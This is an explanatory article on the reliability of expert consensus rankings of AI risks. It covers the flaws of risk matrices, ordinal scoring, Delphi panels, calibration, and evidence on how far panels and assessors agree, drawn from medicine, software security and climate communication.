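# How reliable are expert consensus rankings of AI risks?

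## What is a consensus risk ranking, and what would make one reliable?

A consensus risk ranking is an ordered list of risks that a group produces by combining its members' ratings or votes. In artificial intelligence (AI), such lists cover risks ranging from security flaws in chatbots to weapons development and the concentration of power. People usually make them to guide where effort goes, such as which hazard a company tests for first or which one a regulator writes rules about. They rely on group judgment because many of these harms have happened rarely or never. The reliability of a ranking depends partly on what exactly the group is rating.

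### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood is the probability that an event happens, and severity is the size of the harm if it does. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) treats likelihood and probability as synonyms in its glossary and lists several ways to combine likelihood and severity. One is expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

A hypothetical company runs an AI customer-service agent and faces two risks in the coming year. Fraudsters may trick the agent into paying out refunds, with a 50% chance of a $2 million loss and a 10% chance of a $20 million loss, for an expected loss of $3 million (0.5 × $2 million + 0.1 × $20 million). The agent may also leak the whole customer database, with a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, for an expected loss of $10 million. Fraud ranks first by likelihood, but the leak ranks first by severity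 and expected loss. Two experts could therefore agree on every number and still rank the risks differently because they used different measures.

The Society for Risk Analysis warns that expected consequences, such as expected loss, can be informative for large populations but are not informative in every situation. An insurer with thousands of similar clients would see average losses of about $10 million per client, but the single company would lose either nothing or a billion dollars, which might put it out of business. The glossary also gives a fuller description of risk as a list of scenarios with a probability and a consequence for each. Such a list does not by itself put risks in order, so anyone who wants a ranking has to compress it somehow.

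### What an ordinal score can carry

Dollars and probabilities are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so ten is twice five. Panels often use ordinal scales instead, whose levels, such as minor, severe and catastrophic, have an order but no defined distance between them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew this distinction in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) and explained that the levels of an ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that keeps their order. The levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 3, 4, 10.

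Multiplying ordinal scores therefore has no defined meaning, for example when a team rates two risks for likelihood and severity on five levels each and multiplies the numbers.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Product with severity numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product with severity numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 2 | highest level | 10 | 20 |
| Risk Y | 4 | third level | 12 | 12 |

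Both numberings are equally faithful to what the raters said, yet risk Y ranks higher under one and risk X under the other. Sums also depend on the numbering, since they tie at 7 under the first but are 12 and 7 under the second. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that such numbers are only placeholders for the labels, and that people who would never multiply the words "high" and "moderate" readily multiply the digits that replace them.

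Mean ratings across a panel have the same weakness. If three experts give one risk 3, 3 and 3 and another risk 1, 2 and 5, the means are 3 and about 2.7. Relabeling the top level from 5 to 10 raises the second mean to about 4.3, which reverses the order. The medians stay at 3 and 2.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal scores often "leads to fruitful results", and thought that outlawing it would serve no good purpose. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They argued that choosing statistical methods by scale type does not work, that the right analysis depends on the question, and that the supposedly forbidden statistics have proved useful in a wide range of situations. They have a point, and a mean of ordinal ratings can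 be useful, but the case for using one is strongest where the steps between levels are roughly even. On a severity scale that runs from a few injuries to a million deaths, the steps are very uneven, so the numbers chosen for the levels can determine how the risks rank.

Adding scores does make sense when each level stands for the same multiple of the level below, say ten times. The scores then behave like logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, though the result is less accurate if the multiples are unequal. Krisper describes a safety method from the car industry that adds three ranks of roughly this sort, for severity, exposure and controllability.

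### Matrices, Delphi panels and votes

The most familiar way to rank risks is with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority level to each combination of likelihood and severity. Assessors choose the factors, rate each risk on them, combine the ratings, sort the results and decide which risks to reduce. One American military standard, MIL-STD-882C, has five levels of frequency and four of severity, and it rates each of the twenty combinations high, medium or low. A catastrophic but improbable hazard is rated medium, and so is a negligible but frequent one. Governments also use risk matrices. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which plots threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

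In a Delphi panel, by contrast, experts rate the risks anonymously and give their reasons, then see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their ratings, usually over two or three rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 272 experts and 24 AI risks. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of status and conformity, and exchanging reasons helps clear up disagreements that come only from reading a definition differently. At the end, the organisers average the ratings and rank the risks by those averages. A Delphi panel can rate risks on an ordinal scale or state probabilities, since the method doesn't specify a scale.

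A committee can also vote, which requires no severity scale. The organisers circulate a list of candidate risks, members pick or order the ones they consider most important, and the organisers count the ballots and keep the top ten. The tally measures support, so a risk with sixty votes is not necessarily twice as large as one with thirty. The list also leaves out the risk in eleventh place, even if it missed by a narrow margin. The best-known top-ten list for AI comes from OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, and covers applications that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

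### Who uses the rankings, and what the standards ask

OWASP's readers are developers, software architects and security teams, who have to decide which weaknesses to fix. Delphi rankings are meant for governments and AI companies, which have to divide limited resources among many hazards. Organisations that must run their own risk-management process fall between these two groups, and two documents matter most to them.

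The first comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It says organisations should give the highest risks in a given context the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. Where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. The detailed tables in *AI RMF 1.0* list the kinds of evidence that should inform the judgment: expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. They also say organisations should set the order of treatment by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods", of which a severity ranking covers only impact.

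NIST does not prescribe a scoring formula or an acceptable level of risk. It also notes that a developer and a company deploying the developer's model may see the risks differently, so it matters whose consensus a ranking records.

The other document is ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization. ISO offers it as guidance and does not intend it for certification. Saeri and colleagues summarise it as advising organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact, but the clauses on criteria, evaluation and treatment in ISO (2018) are less prescriptive. Each organisation sets its own criteria, decides how to determine the level of risk, and compares its analysis with the criteria to see where it needs to act. It may decide to analyse a risk further or do nothing. When it selects treatments, it weighs their benefits against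 cost and effort, and its plan should state the order in which it will carry them out. ISO also wants organisations to document differences of opinion and bias and communicate them to decision makers, which a bare list of ranks does not do.

More recent guidance leans towards common units. In October 2026 NIST opened for comment a draft on managing technology risk in organisations of all sizes. The announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" among the fields concerned. The draft is meant to express risk scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks when they allocate money.

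### Checking probabilities against events

When experts state probabilities, an analyst can later check them against what happened. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

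Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance that a regulator will fine an AI company before the end of the year. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the regulator does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for judging whether a forecaster has any skill.

Good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. If three of ten possible incidents occur, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but does not rank any incident above another. A second forecaster who gave 90% to the three that occurred and 10% to the rest is slightly miscalibrated, since the events at 90% happened every time, but has the order right and a better Brier score of 0.01.

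These tools are hard to apply to most AI risk rankings for two reasons. First, a Brier score requires numerical probabilities, so it can't be computed for a purely ordinal ranking or a label such as "severe". Second, the score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If one expert puts a catastrophe at 1% and another at 3%, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009, although the second expert thinks the risk is three times as large. Only many such questions, or a catastrophe, would clearly separate their scores. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend training experts in calibration beforehand, as well as using diverse panels and formal procedures such as the Delphi method.

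### Four tests of reliability

Risk analysts use the word reliability in a narrow sense. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the extent to which repeating an assessment yields the same results, and defines validity as the degree to which the assessment describes what it sets out to describe. The meaning of both terms depends on the kind of analysis, as Aven and Heide (2009) observed in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* when they compared methods based on relative frequencies with Bayesian methods, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief. A panel's view of a future AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, and there is seldom a frequency to check it against.

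Somebody with a safety budget to spend needs more than repeatability. There are four things to ask of a ranking:

- Does the format keep risks in their true order?
- Would the exercise give the same result if repeated?
- Does the result match what happens?
- Does it lead to good choices of work?

A risk ranking can be repeatable and still be wrong. Krisper retells an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under the military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill is negligible and is rated "medium", while a ten-pound spill is at least marginal and is rated "high". Over a week, the small leak adds up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one. Two engineers who read the categories the same way would therefore put the leaks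 in the same wrong order every time.

Agreement within a panel doesn't protect against this, since its members may share a mistake. Aven and colleagues warn of experts who reach "an unwarranted consensus" that hides gaps in what anybody knows. A small panel may also find the right order by luck, and a second panel of the same size may miss it.

Comparing a ranking with events can also mislead, at least over a short period. If the company with the customer-service agent has a 1% chance of a database leak each year, and the years are independent, there is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without one. After ten years without a leak, a list that put fraud first and the leak last would fit the company's incident log very well, even though ranking by expected loss would reverse the order.

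Even a ranking with the right order and accurate numbers can be a poor guide to what to work on. Suppose the company has $1 million to spend. The best available protection against a leak lowers that risk by 2%, which takes $200,000 off an expected loss of $10 million. Spending the same money on refund checks halves the fraud risk, which reduces the expected loss from fraud by $1.5 million. The NIST tables mention available methods next to impact and likelihood because risks differ in tractability, or how much they fall for a given amount of extra work. A manager who followed the ranking by expected loss would spend the million on the leak and forgo $1.3 million of expected benefit.

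## Do risk matrices and severity scales keep risks in the right order?

A risk matrix sorts risks into a few priority levels. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one, where a risk's size is its probability times its consequence. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%).

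### The smallest possible matrix

A two-by-two matrix shows where the errors come from. Probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above the cut, low if both are below it, and medium if only one is above. Every high risk has a product above 0.25 and every low risk has a product below 0.25, so the matrix always puts a high and a low risk in the right order. Medium risks have products from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps both other groups. If probability and consequence are independent and all values are equally likely, a quarter of risks are high and a quarter are low, so only one random pair in eight consists of a high risk and a low one. For every other pair, the matrix either gives a tie or may have the order wrong.

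A matrix can still be useful without ordering risks with certainty. Under the same assumptions, the medium risk is actually the smaller one in about 17% of medium-low pairs and the larger one in about 2% of medium-high pairs. If a coin toss settles ties, the matrix orders about 76% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% for coin tosses alone. So even a crude matrix is much better than guessing, as long as probability and consequence are unrelated.

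### When the worst risks are also the rarest

A hazard's likelihood and severity are often related. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that severe hazards tend to be rare, partly because people work to prevent them. Lists of AI risks also mix frequent small harms, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, with catastrophes that have never happened.

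In Cox's example, probability falls steadily as consequence rises, so that probability = 0.75 − consequence. The two-by-two matrix then gives these results:

| Consequence | Probability | Level | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | medium | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |
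| 0.7 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |

Every medium risk on the line is smaller than every low one. If the consequence is c, the product of probability and consequence is c × (0.75 − c), which equals 0.1406 − (c − 0.375)². This product peaks at c = 0.375 and falls on both sides. Low risks have c between 0.25 and 0.5, so their products are at least 0.125. Medium risks lie further from the peak, so their products are below 0.125.

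If the risks lie evenly along this line, the matrix rates two thirds of them medium and one third low. Four in nine random pairs then contain one of each, and the matrix puts all of those pairs in the wrong order. If coin tosses decide the remaining pairs, where both risks have the same rating, only about 28% of all pairs end up in the right order, which is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

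To see how well a risk matrix orders real risks, Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to build one for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more common infections tended to be milder, with a correlation between frequency and severity of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfectly inverse order. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium had a higher risk value than every infection it rated low. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four made-up infections that fitted the general trend. The matrix rated two of these medium, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a very common and mild infection, was rated low with an estimated value of 10.

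The test was fairly lenient, because the same severity categories determined both an infection's place in the matrix and its calculated risk. It still suggests that Cox's worst case is rarer than the strong correlation alone would imply. Vatanpour and colleagues advise organisations to keep using matrices but treat the results as one input to a decision.

### Which colourings are consistent

Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid the worst errors. The blog Eight to Late, in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the three conditions for a matrix whose top priority is red and whose bottom priority is green:

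- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** if probability and consequence both rise, a risk cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

A grid cannot always keep risks in the right order because risks of equal size lie on a curve. For example, a probability of 0.9 and a consequence of 0.2 give the same product as 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 0.9. This curve slopes downwards, while the cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve cuts through cells.

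So a red cell and a green cell cannot share an edge. A curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave some green risks above it and some red risks below it, which violates weak consistency. The row for the lowest probability and the column for the lowest consequence also cannot contain a red cell, because both include values close to zero. For example, a risk with the highest level of consequence might have a probability of 0.001, and its probability times its consequence would then be smaller than that of many risks in the green corner.

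Together, the three conditions allow only one way to colour a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix in three colours. The row and column for the lowest ratings are green. The red cells are in the opposite corner, with one in the smaller matrix and four in the larger. All other cells are yellow.

This result is a problem for assessing catastrophic risks, because on a four-by-four matrix with equal steps, every risk with a probability below 25% is green, even if its consequence is the worst on the scale. The colours also guarantee the correct order only between red and green risks. A risk with a probability of 0.2 and a consequence of 0.95 is green, while one with 0.3 for both is yellow, although the green risk is about twice as large (0.19 against 0.09).

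### Large differences inside one cell

Range compression, or giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes, is easier to see with dollar amounts. Suppose an AI company uses these levels:

| Level | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1% | below $1 million |
| 2 | 1–10% | $1–10 million |
| 3 | 10–50% | $10–100 million |
| 4 | 50–90% | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 5 | above 90% | above $10 billion |

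Risks in the cell for likelihood level 3 and loss level 4 all get the same score, but their expected losses range from $10 million (10% of $100 million) to $5 billion (50% of $10 billion), a 500-fold spread. The real data in the matrix of blood infections show the same problem, with the largest "low" risk about a thousand times as large as the smallest.

Wide levels can also reverse the order of two risks. A 60% chance of losing $90 million scores 4 × 3 = 12, and a 9% chance of losing $9 billion scores 2 × 4 = 8. The expected losses are $54 million and $810 million, so the risk with the lower score has 15 times the expected loss. Adding the levels instead of multiplying them gives 7 and 6, which is still the wrong order.

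The top level of a severity scale is often the widest because it has no upper limit. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) warns that such catch-all levels hide outliers. If the top level for AI risks were "more than 1,000 deaths", an accident that kills 2,000 people would get the same rating as human extinction, which would kill about four million times as many.

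A panel that rates severity alone has the same difficulty, and wide levels make mean ratings even less dependable. Suppose that levels 1 to 5 stand for losses of $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. If nine experts put a risk at level 2 and a tenth puts it at level 5, its mean rating is 2.3, but the mean of the dollar estimates is about $1 billion. A risk that all ten put at level 3, or $100 million, would rank above it. Whether that order is wrong depends on how seriously one takes the tenth expert, and a panel that ranks by mean rating largely settles that question without discussing it.

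Defenders of matrices reply that exact order matters less than critics suppose. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017), a risk consultant who helped build software for making matrices, argues that any risk in the top ten needs attention, whether it is third or fourth. Talbot adds that every assessment tool gives some unequal risks the same rating, and that managers rarely use a matrix alone. These are fair points about small errors near the top of a list, but they are less convincing for 15-fold errors, since a company that acts only on scores of 10 or more would deal with the $90 million risk and leave the $9 billion one.

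Cox's standard, expected loss, may also be the wrong measure, as it can be for a company that a single loss would bankrupt. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. But this doesn't justify the scores in the example, which rank the smaller, more frequent loss higher. Wall also criticises matrices for leaving such preferences out or hiding them in unexplained numbers. A US Army matrix, for instance, weights consequence at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4 with no stated reason.

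### What published matrices look like

Reversals matter mainly if they occur outside invented examples. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) looked for them in oil and gas industry papers. They searched a petroleum engineering database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices, including 407 from 2000 or later. They kept the 68 that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one, then removed papers that repeated the same example, leaving 30.

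All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight of them, a yellow cell could hold a larger expected loss than red cells. The sample covers what supporters of matrices publish rather than a random selection of oil companies, and it doesn't show whether the companies made worse decisions as a result. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions, but they concede that using one may be better than doing nothing.

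They also found that the direction of the scores can change the order of the risks when the scores are multiplied. Most of the papers gave the highest number to the worst level, but five gave it the lowest. Thomas and colleagues took three drilling risks from a published example and scored them both ways on six levels. In the descending version, where the worst level gets the lowest number, the risk with the lowest product has the highest priority.

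| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Ascending score | Descending score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

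The blowout moves from last to first even though nobody has changed their judgments. The losses are midpoints of ranges, and the $50 million for a blowout assumes an upper limit of $80 million. With these figures, the blowout has by far the largest expected loss, so the more common ascending scale is badly wrong to rank it last. The order of the other two hardly matters because their expected losses are almost equal.

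Multiplying the scores causes the reversal. On a six-level scale, changing direction turns a score s into 7 − s. If the two scores are a and b, their sum becomes 14 − (a + b), so the largest sum becomes the smallest and the priorities stay the same. The product becomes 49 − 7(a + b) + ab, which can put the risks in a new order. Adding and multiplying don't always give the same priorities, although Talbot maintains that their practical results are the same. A risk with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 ranks above a risk with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3 by addition (6 against 5), but below it by multiplication (5 against 6).

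The ranking also depends on where the limits between levels are set. Thomas and colleagues started the likelihood scale at 1% and made each limit a fixed multiple of the one before. On the ascending scale, loss of well control ranks first of the three risks if the multiple is 2.15, last if it is 2.2, and second if it is 2.25. No user of a matrix could justify choosing one of these multiples over another.

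### Where assessors place a risk

The examples so far have used known probabilities and losses. In practice, assessors have to estimate both, and many risks have several possible losses. The fraud risk in the opening example could cost the company $2 million or $20 million, which fall at different levels on the scale above. Cox argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users may therefore give opposite ratings to the same risks.

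A common remedy is to agree on which outcome to rate. The UK's National Risk Register uses a reasonable worst-case scenario. Talbot recommends the worst credible outcome and suggests splitting a risk where necessary. For example, a minor injury, a major injury and a death from slipping on a wet kitchen floor would count as three risks. Agreeing on the outcome makes ratings easier to compare, but rating a single scenario still ignores the others.

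Words such as "frequent" are another source of disagreement. One of the oil-industry papers used "frequent" for events that happen more than once a year, and another used it for events that happen more than once in ten years. Defining the words does not always fix this. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants took "very likely" to mean anything from 43% to 99%, even though guidelines defined it as a probability above 90%. Krisper describes a similar ambiguity in the car industry's safety method, where exposure to a hazard can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of driving time it takes up. The choice can move a component into a lower safety class and halve the cost of developing it, so there may be an incentive to choose the reading that leads to this.

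People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Thomas and colleagues checked this in the six oil-industry papers that listed enough risks, and found that 83% of likelihood scores fell between the extremes, compared with 52% of consequence scores. Evenly spread scores on a five-level scale would put 60% in the middle three levels, so only the likelihood scores seem to bunch in the middle. Some of this bunching may be accurate, since many of the risks could have had middling probabilities. Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found a similar pattern in other industry data, with likelihood scores near the centre and consequence scores pushed upwards. If assessors avoided the lowest likelihood when scoring rare catastrophes, their scores would make those catastrophes look more probable than they believe them to be.

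Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar or even identical rankings if they define the risks and the levels well. But *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) found that assessors could give vastly different ratings to the same hazard in public leisure activities, including travel. The ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt trace the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which clearer definitions would not change. Experts on AI also disagree about fundamental matters, so there is little reason to expect their ratings to agree more closely.

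### How people read a matrix

A matrix's ratings also have to be clear to people who took no part in the rating. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this in two randomized online experiments with members of the British public. Participants compared hypothetical flood risks in 18 questions, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

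In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices. Those who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 questions correctly on average, and those who saw the text answered 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the severe end did slightly better than those who saw the text, averaging 7.75.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, varied the numbers on the scales. The researchers told everyone that each level stood for five times as much as the one below. Half saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the 1-to-625 labels. The effect size (f) was 0.41, and psychologists usually count 0.4 as large. It fell only to 0.34 when the researchers left out the questions that people could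 answer by reading the new labels directly.

The labels seem to have mattered more than the grid. With the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key, people who read plain text answered 10.9 questions correctly, about as many as those who saw a matrix. Even the best groups got only around 60% right. These were laypeople with little practice, and professionals might do better, but training doesn't guarantee it. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so with logarithmic scales.

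Colour may also mislead readers. *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) reports randomized experiments on whether people prefer to reduce a risk when doing so moves it into a cell of another colour. Some participants did, even when that option brought no advantage. The effect was inconsistent across levels of impact, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. They suggest leaving out the colours if the aim is to inform people without bias, but note that colours could help persuade people to act.

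### What better design can fix

The most useful change is to make each level the same multiple of the one below it, on both axes, and to add the levels instead of multiplying them. With tenfold levels, losses of $10–100 million could be level 3, $100 million–$1 billion level 4 and $1–10 billion level 5, while likelihoods of 1–10% could be level 2 and 10–100% level 3. The 60% chance of losing $90 million then scores 3 + 3 = 6, and the 9% chance of losing $9 billion scores 2 + 5 = 7, which is the right order. Reversing the direction of the scale also no longer changes which risk ranks higher.

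This design also limits how large the remaining errors can be, provided that every level has a lower and an upper bound. Each score leaves the true value uncertain by a factor of ten, so two risks with the same total can differ by up to a factor of 100. If the totals are one point apart, the risk with the lower total may be up to ten times as large as the other. For example, a 90% chance of losing $90 million has a total of 6 and an expected loss of $81 million, while a 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 billion has a total of 7 and an expected loss of $12 million. If the totals are two or more points apart, the order is always right.

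Spacing levels by equal multiples therefore reduces Cox's problem with rare and severe risks but doesn't remove it. When severity rises about as fast as likelihood falls, many risks get equal or neighbouring totals, so the scores can't reliably put them in order. Narrower levels would help, but covering losses from $1 million to $10 billion would take 14 levels if each were double the last, and with that many, assessors might as well estimate a number directly. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices*, favours logarithmic scales and suggests plotting risks on a continuous diagram instead of sorting them into cells. Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of ranges and probabilities.

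An expert who has no idea whether a catastrophe has a 0.1% or a 10% chance won't find out by replacing "unlikely" with a percentage. Vatanpour and colleagues say they have no viable alternative to offer where assessors know little about frequency and severity. But a range of estimates would at least show the uncertainty that a single matrix cell hides.

Cox described matrices as "too widespread (and convenient) to make cessation of use an attractive option", and advised using them with caution and explaining the judgments built into them. For a ranking of AI risks, that means publishing the limits of each level, the scenario that the experts rated and how their scores were combined, so that readers can check whether another reasonable choice would change the order.

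## Would another panel, another list or another voting rule give the same order?

A risk ranking usually comes from one panel, one list and one way of counting the answers. Researchers in medicine, software security and environmental policy have varied these choices, and their results give some idea of how much an AI ranking might depend on them.

### Separate panels with the same task

The most direct test is to give the same questions to several panels. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, did this for the RAND–UCLA appropriateness method, which researchers use to judge whether doctors perform a procedure too often or too rarely. Experts read short patient scenarios and rate the balance of risk and benefit from 1 to 9. Under the usual rule, given in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a procedure is inappropriate if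 the median rating is 1 to 3 and appropriate if it is 7 to 9, unless the panel's ratings are sharply opposed, such as a 1 and a 9.

The researchers studied coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each procedure, they formed three panels of nine experts, chosen at random from specialist societies' nominees. Each panel worked independently.

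| Judgment | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two panels each call 5 of 100 scenarios inappropriate, and three of the five are the same, they agree on 96 scenarios. Had each picked its five at random, they would have agreed on 90.5 on average, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.58. Similarly, agreement of 95% with a kappa of 0.52 suggests that the panels rarely called revascularisation inappropriate and often chose different scenarios when they did.

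When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, while the share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not be the only basis for deciding a patient's care. A later review that Shekelle co-wrote, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), was more favourable.

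Ranking risks is harder for a panel than making a yes-or-no judgment, because the panel has to separate risks that are close in severity. Suppose that, across a whole profession, the average severity ratings of two AI risks differ by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and that individual ratings of each risk have a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings vary independently, a random panel of nine has about a 66% chance of ranking the two risks in the same order as the whole profession would. Two such panels would agree with each other only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 100 experts on each panel, the figures rise to 92% and 86%.

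With 272 experts, the panel that ranked AI risks for Saeri and colleagues should be less exposed to chance than a small committee. But a larger panel doesn't help if organisers always recruit from the same circles. Running two panels side by side would at least show how much chance affects the results, and Delphi studies can plan for this from the start. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth*, a protocol for an online Delphi study, describes a plan to compare the final results of two panels.

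### One flaw, many scores

Panels can disagree partly because their members are inconsistent. Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. Different assessors are supposed to arrive at the same score. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* by having 196 people who use CVSS at work score four flaws each.

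One of the eight questions, called Scope, is whether an attack on one component can affect resources outside that component's security boundary. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined this question, about 60% of participants answered no and 40% yes. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variance of the answers with the variance that random answers would have. A 60–40 split has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and coin tosses have a variance of 0.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04. The coefficients for Scope were between 0.04 and 0.08.

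Participants' own scores also changed over time. Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again. Depending on the flaw, between 34% and 56% of them chose a different severity level, such as high instead of medium, and 68% changed their level for at least one flaw.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked flaws and questions that experts had described as contentious, so these figures probably overstate the inconsistency of everyday scoring. But they cite an earlier experiment by Holm and Afridi, who chose most of their flaws at random and still found that 38% of evaluations differed in severity from the official US database. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Consulting the documentation while scoring helped, yet about 30% of participants had never read it, so some of the disagreement is fixable. Version 4.0 of the system has also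 dropped Scope.

A panel's average is steadier than one person's score because individual errors partly cancel out, but they don't cancel if many members misunderstand a question in the same way. AI risk categories such as "loss of control" are much vaguer than a specific flaw in a specific program, so they are easier to misunderstand.

### How people read "likely"

Panels often report probabilities in words, and the same word can mean different probabilities to different people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences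 based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the official definitions, and others saw a numerical range next to each word.

When a sentence about past temperatures used "very likely", a quarter of the participants took it to mean less than 70%. People who saw no numbers in the text gave a median estimate of 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the text included numerical ranges, the medians fell to 24% and 17%. The ranges also reduced the share of estimates outside the official limits from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put at least two terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. Letting people look up the definitions helped much less.

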